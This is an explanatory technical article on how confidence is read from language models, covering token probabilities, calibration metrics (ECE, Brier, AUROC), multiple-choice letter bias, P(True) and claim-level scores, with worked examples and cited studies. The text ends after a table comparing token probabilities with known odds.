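# Confidence signals inside language models: token probabilities, sampling spread and prediction-set size

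## What does it mean for a language model's confidence to be calibrated?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, assigning a probability to every piece that could come next. Researchers use these probabilities, and other numbers computed from them or from repeated answers, as confidence scores, which are numbers from 0 to 1 that estimate the probability that an answer is correct. A confidence score is calibrated when it matches how often answers are correct, so about 70% of answers with a score of 0.7 are right. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces the usual way of checking calibration to tables that meteorologists had compiled by 1920, which compared forecast probabilities with the actual weather.

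Developers of current models rarely publish calibration results. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports for recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine reported results on dozens of benchmarks but not on calibration, although OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had included it.

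### From text to probabilities

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a raw score for each token in its vocabulary, the token's logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into the next-token distribution:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, usually 1. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities at temperature 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 2 flattens them to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Temperature changes the gaps between the probabilities but not the order of the tokens.

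To produce text, a program picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. It can always take the most probable token, or it can sample, meaning that it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. With sampling, the same question can get different answers on different runs. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $n$ tokens to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it:

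$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This product is the sequence likelihood. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a sequence likelihood of 0.68.

What these numbers mean depends on how the model was trained. A base model has had only pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The training loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches that of the text. Developers turn a base model into a post-trained model by training it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and usually also on rewards based on human preferences or automatic checks of the answer. A reasoning model is a post-trained model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

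Wagner and Abend (2025) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that pre-training and reward-based training have different ideal outputs. Pre-training teaches a model to match the frequencies in its training data. Reward-based training scores individual responses, so a model gets the most reward by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring response. In practice, developers add a penalty that keeps the model near its earlier distribution, but the reward still tends to push it towards polarization, the concentration of nearly all probability on one option, right or wrong.

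### Writing an answer and being right

A token probability is the probability that the model will write a particular token. Reading it as the probability that what the model writes is true requires a further assumption. Wagner and Abend illustrate the difference with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that reproduces human text will write "heads" as often as people do in that context, which may be more often than the coin lands heads. A model built to guess correctly as often as possible should give "heads" a probability of 1. Only a model that estimates the probability of the event itself should give it 0.6. Each distribution is right for some purpose, and the softmax formula doesn't determine which one a given model has.

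A second problem is that a model can word the same answer in several ways, which splits the answer's probability among them. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.3 and "The capital of France is Paris" with probability 0.15. No single string has a probability above 0.5, yet the model gives the same answer 95% of the time. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter. For free text, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample many answers, group the ones that mean the same, and use the largest group's share of the samples as the confidence.

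Wagner and Abend conclude that token probabilities are the wrong source for probabilities about the world, and that a model should instead report such probabilities explicitly in its output. Their argument establishes that token probabilities are not guaranteed to be calibrated, meaning that they may not match probabilities about the world. Only measurement can show how close the match is in practice. Nakkiran and colleagues report that base models are remarkably well calibrated on question answering once answers are grouped by meaning.

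### The definition and the reliability diagram

The standard definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, who found that the deep image classifiers of the time had an average confidence well above their accuracy, while a small older network did not. Write $c$ for the confidence score of an answer. The score is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\text{answer is correct} \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

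If a model is calibrated, we should expect 80 of every 100 answers with a confidence score of 0.8 to be correct. Calibration applies to groups of answers because a single answer is either right or wrong, and neither outcome can show that 0.8 was a bad score for it.

Scores vary continuously, so hardly any two answers share the same one, and calibration cannot be checked directly at each exact score. The usual solution is to sort answers into bins, such as all those with scores between 0.7 and 0.8, and compute the average score and the share of correct answers in each bin. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct answers against the average score. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, because accuracy is lower than the score, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many answers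 each bin holds, so a large gap may involve only a handful of answers.

### Three measures and one example

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence over the bins, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the number of answers in all.

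The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, where $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true probabilities.

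AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, or how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets won, with a tie counting as half a win. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 wrong answers tend to score higher than correct ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged but can ruin calibration.

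In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, 60 have a confidence score of 0.95, and 45 of those (75%) are right. The other 40 have a score of 0.65, and 26 of those (65%) are right. The gap between score and accuracy is 0.20 for the first group and 0 for the second. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

Now suppose we replace every answer's score with 0.71, the overall share of correct answers. All the answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.71, so the ECE is 0. Correct and incorrect answers all have the same score, so AUROC is 0.5. The new scores are perfect by ECE but don't help anyone decide which answers to double-check.

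| Scores for the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.65 (original) | 0.12 | 0.2275 | 0.558 |
| 0.71 for every answer | 0 | 0.2059 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 and 0.65 (true rate of each group) | 0 | 0.2035 | 0.558 |

*CALIBER* (2026) and *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) both warn about this well-known weakness and report ECE together with a measure of ranking. The Brier score combines both properties, but in this example it too improves when the constant replaces the original scores, because those scores discriminate only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.558. Replacing them removes a calibration penalty of 0.024 (0.6 × 0.20²) and loses only 0.0024 in discrimination. The true group rates have a better Brier score than the constant, by that same 0.0024, whereas both have an ECE of 0.

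Whether calibration or discrimination matters more depends on the use. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it doesn't require the scores themselves to mean anything. But their example in favor of calibration, a model that is right 90% of the time and has noticeably lower confidence in its errors, depends on discrimination. A constant score of 0.9 would be calibrated for this model but would not flag any errors. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because its two signals can rank answers well without being probabilities. One is the agreement among a few sampled answers, which can take only a few values, and the other is a self-reported number that is often on the wrong scale. A good ranking is enough to send the most doubtful tenth of answers to a human, but weighing the harm from a possible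 error against the effort of a check requires a calibrated number.

### What the bins do to ECE

ECE depends on the choice of bins and can come out too low or too high. It comes out too low when a wide bin combines scores that are too high with scores that are too low, because the errors cancel. If 38 of the forty answers at 0.65 in the example were right, the scores would be too low by 0.30 for that group and too high by 0.20 for the other. With a separate bin for each group, the ECE would be 0.24. With a single bin, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 0.83, so the ECE would be 0.

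Narrow bins create errors by chance. If each bin holds one answer, its accuracy is 0 or 1, so even a perfect score of 0.7 looks badly off. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) calculate the size of this effect for $n$ outcomes whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With $m$ bins, scores equal to the true probabilities have a measured error of the order of $\sqrt{m/n}$, while a constant score of 1/2 falls into one bin and has an error of the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 bins, the true probabilities therefore look roughly ten times worse than the uninformative constant score. When Lu and colleagues evaluated versions of an image classifier, the relation between calibration error and predictive quality reversed between 5 bins and 2,000.

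Some researchers use bins with equal numbers of answers instead of equal widths. This avoids nearly empty bins, but researchers must still choose how many bins to use. A more basic flaw is that ECE is discontinuous, which Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues (2024) study in detail in *How Flawed Is ECE?*. Suppose half of all answers are right and every answer has a score of 0.5, so that ECE is 0. The score of each correct answer then rises to 0.501, and that of each wrong answer falls to 0.499. If a bin boundary lies at 0.5, ECE jumps to 0.499, even though each score moved by only 0.001.

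Smoothed variants replace the bins with a sliding average, so small changes in the scores produce small changes in the measure. Błasiok and Nakkiran's SmoothECE first takes the difference between outcome and score for every answer. At each point of the scale, it averages these differences, using a bell curve to give answers with nearby scores more weight than distant ones. It then adds up the absolute values of the averages, weighted by how many scores lie near each point. The width of the bell curve serves the same purpose as the bin width, but the user does not choose it. As *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes, an algorithm searches for the width that equals the resulting error. On one dataset in Błasiok and Nakkiran's paper, ECE with 15 bins was 0.161 and SmoothECE was 0.138.

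Smoothing does not fix the problem with constant scores, however. When all 100 answers are scored at 0.71, SmoothECE is still 0 because the differences cancel at every point. Lu and colleagues propose squaring the total error in each bin instead. In expectation, the result is the sum of a part that is zero when the scores are the true probabilities and a part due to chance that the scores cannot change. A forecaster can therefore no longer gain by reporting anything other than the true probabilities.

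### Calibrated on which questions?

Each of these measures is an average over a set of questions, and changing the set can change the result. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four answers, all scored 0.8, whose true chances of being correct are 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. Those chances average 0.8, so the scores are perfectly calibrated over the whole set. But if the first two questions are about geography and the last two about politics, the score is overconfident for geography, where answers are right 65% of the time, and underconfident for politics, where they are right 95% of the time.

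For a general-purpose model, the differences can be much larger than that. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) contrasts questions about US state capitals with requests for citations to theorems in functional analysis, and notes that even perfect calibration can be an average over both. Calibration within each topic is a stricter condition, and checking it requires labelled answers for every topic. Topics can't be narrowed indefinitely, because calibration can't be checked on a single question. An ECE measured on trivia questions therefore describes the model only on those questions, with that prompt and that rule for marking answers. Calibration on medical questions would need to be measured separately.

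### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

A low confidence score can have two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the world, and would remain even if the model knew more. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives tomorrow's temperature as an example. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which more training or a reference work could supply. For example, when Shorinwa and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2, it answered 6 instead of 5.

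In language models, aleatoric uncertainty often comes from ambiguous wording. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) quotes the question "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", to which both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are accepted answers. If a model gives each answer half the time, its confidence in either is 0.5. If both count as correct, the model is always right and looks underconfident, though it may know everything relevant. If only one counts as correct, it is right half the time, and the same confidence is perfectly calibrated on this question.

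Ambiguous questions make confidence scores less useful for predicting errors. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested six measures of uncertainty and found that they predicted errors better on unambiguous questions than on questions with several plausible answers, where the error rate was much the same whether uncertainty was low or high. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found that current methods work well on unambiguous questions but do little better than random guessing on ambiguous ones. Ambiguity is also common in tests that are supposed to be free of it. Staliūnaitė and colleagues classed about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions, as underspecified. Results on such datasets probably understate how well the scores track missing knowledge, and overstate how well they would do on the vaguer questions people actually ask.

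The distinction matters because a search or further training can help with missing knowledge, while an ambiguous question calls for a clarification or several answers. ECE, the Brier score and AUROC all treat the two kinds of uncertainty alike, and separating them is harder than the definitions suggest. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, found the two mixed together in the signals they tested and treat the division as only approximate. Even the concept of epistemic uncertainty is disputed. *Position* (2025), a critique of the distinction, considers a learner that has ruled out all but two explanations of its data, each of which predicts a different outcome with certainty. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by the disagreement between the remaining explanations, but close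 to zero if measured by how many remain.

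## How is confidence read from token probabilities?

A one-token answer is the easiest to score, because the probability of that token is the probability of the whole answer. Multiple-choice questions produce such answers when the prompt lists lettered options and stops just before the letter. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that the largest Anthropic base model they studied, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of questions in this format. They stress that the prompt must show the options, because otherwise the model can split its probability among different wordings of an answer.

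### Option probabilities

To get a confidence score, a program sends the prompt and requests the logarithms of the next token's probabilities. Some commercial services supply these, usually for only the 20 most probable tokens. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) gives the usual next step. The program keeps the entries for the option letters, turns them back into probabilities and divides each by their sum:

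$$c(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in Y} p(y' \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $Y$ is the set of option letters. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.42, B 0.14, C 0.10 and D 0.04. The remaining 0.30 goes to other tokens, such as a line break or the word "The". The four option probabilities add up to 0.70, and dividing each by 0.70 gives renormalized probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.06. The model's answer is A, with a confidence of 0.60.

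The raw 0.42 can mislead, because the missing 0.30 is not necessarily a sign of general doubt. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) started from the assumption that it was, but found that the total probability on the letters depended mainly on how well the model had picked up the task. The raw values therefore gave a misleading picture of the model's calibration, and renormalizing improved calibration considerably.

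Renormalized probabilities add up to 1 even when every option is wrong, so they only compare the listed options. Kadavath and colleagues tested whether models could also judge each option on its own by replacing the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and showing it 20 solved examples first did not help.

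### Option order and letter preference

An option's letter and its position in the list can both change its probability. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* by moving the correct answer to the same position in every question of MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. Llama 30B, an open model from Meta, scored 68.2% when the correct answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. Falcon 40B Instruct had the opposite bias and scored 38.3% with A and 69.1% with D.

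To separate the effect of an option's letter from that of its position, Zheng and colleagues ran the questions with the letters shuffled, so that B might label the first option or the last, and again with no letters. They measured bias as the spread, across letters, in the share of correct answers the model found. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the spread was 5.5 percentage points originally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. They concluded that the letters are a main cause of the bias, although a clear position effect remained in some models, including Llama 30B. Removing the letters usually lowered accuracy, so it is a poor remedy.

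The effect of letter bias on a confidence score is easiest to work out in odds. Suppose that, on content alone, a model would give the correct answer to a two-option question a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that the letter A multiplies the odds of the option it labels by 1.5. The correct answer then has a probability of 0.86 (odds of 6 to 1) if it is labelled A, and 0.73 (odds of 4 to 1.5) if it is labelled B.

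One remedy is to ask the question in both orders and average the answer's two probabilities, which gives 0.79. With more options, a program can rotate them through the positions, which takes one run per option. Zheng and colleagues propose PriDe, a method that needs fewer runs because it estimates the letter's factor and divides it out. In the example, the odds of A against B are 6 in one order and 0.375 in the other. The content contributes a factor of 4 to the first and 1/4 to the second, so it cancels when we multiply the two odds. The product is 2.25, and its square root is the letter's factor, 1.5. PriDe makes this estimate on a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and applies it to the rest. It doesn't require the correct answers, but it assumes that the factor doesn't depend on the order of the options.

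*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) and *Bits or permutations?* (2026) show that the usual bias scores are the product of a flip rate and a skew. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order of the options. The skew measures how unevenly the model treats the option letters on those questions. A correction can therefore improve the score by reducing the skew, even if just as many answers still depend on the order.

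The models that Zheng and colleagues tested date from 2023 or earlier, but the problem has not disappeared. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four positions and found that some models tended to avoid D. *Bits or permutations?* describes a July 2026 test by Tamba, in which four commercial models showed detectable position bias only where their accuracy was roughly between 60% and 95%. Above that range, a model makes too few errors for the bias to show. A strong model's apparent lack of bias on an easy benchmark is therefore weak evidence about its option probabilities on harder questions.

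### When the reply does not start with the answer

Post-trained models often begin a reply with a word such as "Sure", or decline to answer. The first token then isn't an option letter, but renormalization still produces a score. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.90, C has 0.06 and the other letters share 0.04, renormalization gives C a confidence of 0.60, even though the model may go on to write that the answer is A.

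Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often a model's most probable first letter differs from the option chosen in its written reply. They gave six post-trained models 414 opinion-survey questions, each with the options in ten different orders. The two answers differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals accounted for part of the gap. On MMLU, the smallest model's written answers were right 41.0% of the time and its first-token answers 34.9%. That model refused every question in the "moral scenarios" subject, although each question still had a first-token score.

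Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch between first-token choice and written answer for five of the six. Showing them a sample question that ended in "Answer: C" increased it for most. With that sample, the largest Llama 2 model's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when it was told to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. *Look at the Text* (2024) finds that, where the two methods disagree, the written answers are more stable when the options are reordered.

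Prefilling is a more direct fix. The program writes the start of the model's reply, up to the answer letter, and then reads the probabilities for the next token. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) reports lower calibration error and lower Brier scores with this method on four benchmarks. If the model has already replied, the program can instead read the probabilities at the letter's position in the reply. In a reasoning model, the letter comes after a long chain of reasoning, and a later section covers how that changes the probabilities.

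### P(True)

P(True) extends the one-token method to answers of any length. Kadavath and colleagues first have the model answer a question in its own words, sampling at temperature 1. They then build a second prompt that repeats the question, shows the sampled answer as a proposed answer and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. This prompt stops just before the letter. The program reads the probabilities of the two letters and renormalizes them:

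$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{A})}{p(\text{A}) + p(\text{B})}$$

If the model gives A (true) a probability of 0.63 and B (false) 0.27, P(True) is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.27) = 0.70. The score applies to one particular answer, so it doesn't depend on how many other ways the model could have worded that answer. Computing it requires a second run of the model.

Calibration depends heavily on the prompt. With no examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. When Kadavath and colleagues added 20 solved examples to the prompt, it became reasonably well calibrated. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC, which suggests that they mostly correct the scale of scores that already rank the answers fairly well. The 52-billion-parameter model was far more accurate on answers with a P(True) above 0.5 than on its answers overall.

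They also tried a prompt that lists five sampled answers to the question before the answer to judge. This helped more on short answers, such as trivia and arithmetic, than on long ones, such as computer programs. It also changes what the score measures, because the score can now depend on how much the model's samples agree.

P(True) has two weaknesses by design. In the format above, "True" is always option A, so a model that favors the letter A will have inflated scores. The model also judges its own answer, so an error learned in training can affect both the answer and the judgment. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size had more trouble telling right answers from wrong ones when a large model had written them than when a smaller model had. They suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary between what it would accept and what it would reject.

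### Combining the tokens of a longer answer

A program can also score a longer answer without a second prompt, by combining the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens as it wrote them. Write $p_t$ for the probability of the $t$-th of $n$ tokens, given the question and the tokens before it. One combination is the sequence likelihood, which is their product. The geometric mean is the same product corrected for length:

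$$\text{geometric mean} = \Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t\Bigr)^{1/n} = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_t\Bigr)$$

*CoT-UQ* (2025) uses two simpler combinations as baselines, the arithmetic mean and the minimum:

$$\text{arithmetic mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} p_t \qquad\qquad \text{minimum} = \min_{t}\, p_t$$

Three hypothetical answers show how far these scores can differ.

| Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Minimum |
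|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 | 0.684 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| ten tokens at 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| nine tokens at 0.99, one at 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.30 |

Of the four, only the product is the probability of an event, namely that the model writes exactly this string when sampling at temperature 1. The product falls with every added token. Ten tokens with probability 0.9 each give 0.35 and twenty give 0.12, so ranking answers by their products partly ranks them by length.

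The geometric mean removes this penalty. It is the inverse of perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the token-based confidence score in a comparison of 80 models. But predictable filler inflates it. If the three-token answer in the first row restates part of the question in ten more tokens, each at 0.99, its geometric mean rises from 0.88 to 0.96, although the model's confidence in the content is unchanged.

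Correcting for length improves accuracy on some tasks and lowers it on others. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) had the largest GPT-3 model choose among written-out options by likelihood. Averaging the log-probabilities over each option's tokens raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, which asks for the right continuation of a passage. It lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 67.0% on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions.

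The geometric and arithmetic means can both hide a single doubtful token. The third answer in the table could be a sentence in which everything is predictable except a date. It has the same geometric mean as the first answer and a higher arithmetic mean. The minimum probability reveals the date, but an unusual adjective can lower the minimum just as much, and a longer text is more likely to contain one.

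Mean token entropy uses the whole next-token distribution at each step and not only the probability of the token that the model wrote:

$$\text{mean token entropy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} H_t, \qquad H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log_2 p_t(v)$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at step $t$. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.5. If a single rival has the other half, the entropy is 1 bit. If fifty rivals have 0.01 each, it is 3.8 bits. The token probability is the same in both cases. On the other hand, entropy does not depend on which token the model picked. If sampling happens to draw a token with a probability of 0.02 from a distribution that gives 0.98 to another, the entropy is only 0.14 bits, and the score gives no warning of the unlikely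 choice. Entropy also isn't a number between 0 and 1, so it can rank answers but needs a further conversion before anyone can check its calibration.

For short factual statements, the evidence favors combining token scores in a way that lets one bad token count fully. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, found in early experiments that the highest token entropy in a statement predicted errors noticeably better than the average token entropy. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Token Contradiction*, compared the product, two kinds of mean and the maximum for several token scores, and the product worked best for every score. Averaging may do worse because one wrong name or number is enough to make a statement false. A later section covers long chains of reasoning, which are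 a different case.

### Probability divided among phrasings

None of these combinations solves the problem of one answer having several wordings. Holtzman and colleagues named this problem surface-form competition and showed that it can change which answer a model appears to choose. One of their examples asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A language model spreads probability over every possible string, and much of it goes to "bathtub", which is a good answer but not an option. "Whirlpool bath" gets little because it is a rare phrase, so "puddle" can score higher. In another example, GPT-3 correctly ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" higher when the other option was written "U.S. of A."

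Their correction divides each option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:".

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{p(y \mid \text{question})}{p(y \mid \text{neutral prompt})}$$

Suppose "puddle" has a probability of 0.02 after the question and 0.01 after the neutral prompt, and "whirlpool bath" has 0.004 and 0.0001. The question makes "puddle" twice as likely and "whirlpool bath" 40 times as likely, so the correction picks "whirlpool bath", which has the larger ratio. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%. On HellaSwag it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%. The ratio can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability and can't be used directly as a confidence score.

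In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) worked out how much harm competition between wordings can do. Wordings missing from the list can share only the probability that the listed options leave over. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that option would reach 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still win. This also limits the error in the confidence score, since the total probability of all wordings of "whirlpool bath" lies between 0.55 and 0.65.

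Showing the options in the prompt moves most of the probability onto them. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that when the prompt also included two solved examples, surface-form competition could have changed instruction-trained models' answers in at most 5% of cases. For models that benefited from seeing the options, Holtzman and colleagues' correction generally reduced accuracy. Surface-form competition is therefore a minor problem for current multiple-choice tests, but it remains a serious one for open questions, which have no list of options to show. For those, the usual approach is to sample several answers and group them by meaning, as the next section describes.

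### Discounting tokens that concern only wording

Another approach keeps the single answer and tries to work out which of its tokens matter. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that is asked for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume and writes "density of an object". Only "density" carries the answer, but "of" has by far the largest uncertainty in the paper's illustration.

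They measure a token's relevance by deleting it and having a second, smaller model rate how similar the shortened text is to the original. A large change in meaning indicates high relevance. They scale the relevance values $r_t$ so that they add up to 1, and use them as weights:

$$\text{TokenSAR} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t \log p_t$$

Suppose the four words are single tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, and relevance weights of 0.7, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.2. Without the weights, the geometric mean is 0.66. The weighted mean, $\exp(-\text{TokenSAR})$, is 0.85, much closer to the probability of "density".

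Weighting the tokens had a small measured benefit. Across four post-trained models and two sets of questions, with five sampled answers per question, TokenSAR had an average AUROC of 0.678, compared with 0.644 for the length-corrected score without weights and 0.675 for the plain sum of log-probabilities. A version that compared the five answers with one another reached 0.727, so most of the method's improvement came from agreement among samples rather than token weighting.

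Fadeeva and colleagues' claim-conditioned probability (CCP) distinguishes three reasons a model might divide its probability among several next words. The words may begin different kinds of fact, such as what a person studied or when she graduated. They may be two wordings of one fact, such as "art" and "painting". Or they may state incompatible facts, such as "painting" and "acting". Only this last case suggests that the statement could be wrong.

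To isolate that case, they take the ten most probable words at each position and put each in place of the word that the model wrote. A small entailment model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then compares each new version with the original. It classes the new version as implying the original, contradicting it, or neither. Alternatives of the last kind concern some other fact, and the method drops them:

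$$\text{CCP} = \frac{\text{total probability of words with the same meaning}}{\text{total probability of words with the same or a contradictory meaning}}$$

Suppose the model wrote "painting" with a probability of 0.4, and the alternatives were "art" at 0.1, "acting" at 0.3, "sculpture" at 0.1 and a graduation year at 0.1. CCP ignores the year and counts "art" in favor of "painting", which gives 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56, compared with the raw probability of 0.4. Function words such as "the" automatically get a CCP of 1. The score for a whole statement is the product of the CCPs of its words.

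Fadeeva and colleagues tested the method on biographies of famous people, which they split into single claims. An automatic fact-checker with access to Wikipedia marked each claim. The table gives each score's AUROC for the English biographies.

| Score | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 13B | Jais 13B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Product of token probabilities | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
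| Perplexity | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| P(True) | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

CCP was the best score for all four models, but an AUROC of 0.66 is much closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking. The low result for GPT-3.5 Turbo may be partly because OpenAI's service returned only five alternatives per token. Human annotators checked 100 of Vicuna's claims, and on these CCP reached 0.78, ahead of the automatic fact-checker at 0.72, but 100 claims are too few to establish that ranking. Fadeeva and colleagues didn't test calibration, so CCP has been tested only as a way to rank claims, not as the probability that a claim is true.

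Dentan and colleagues ran a broader test on 16 open models in four European languages. CCP again had the best AUROC overall, ahead of relevance weighting and the simple token scores. It was less good at avoiding false alarms. When it flagged just enough of the most doubtful claims to catch a fifth of the errors, an average of 69% of the flagged claims were wrong. The versions of CCP that performed well also added 46% to the time the model took to write the text, because the entailment model has to run on every alternative.

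In their own method, Dentan and colleagues replace the entailment model with word statistics from Wikipedia. If a model writing a price divides its probability between "699" and "499", the two tokens contradict each other, whereas "an" and "the" would not. They observed that contradictory tokens tend to appear next to the same words, since one can replace the other in a sentence, so counting shared neighbors gives a quick estimate of contradiction. The method reached 78% where CCP reached 69%, and it added only 5.6% to the writing time.

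### Do token probabilities match known odds?

Most questions have only a right or wrong answer, but games of chance also have true probabilities to compare a score with. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten such tasks. Five were acts of chance, such as flipping a coin, and five were free choices from a set, such as picking a Shakespeare play. Each prompt told the model to respond only with the result. A second version of each prompt added that the coin or die was fair, or that the choice should be random. They ran every prompt five times and averaged the probabilities of the tokens the models wrote.

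| Task | True probability | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1, told "fair" or "random" | DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-Chat, told "fair" or "random" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.998 |
| Die roll | 0.167 | 0.96 | 0.924 | 0.3 | 0.593 |
| Playing card | 0.019 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.6 | 0.994 |
| Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.66 | 0.2 | 0.979 | 0.4 |
| Month and day | 0.003 | 0.36 | 0.028 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

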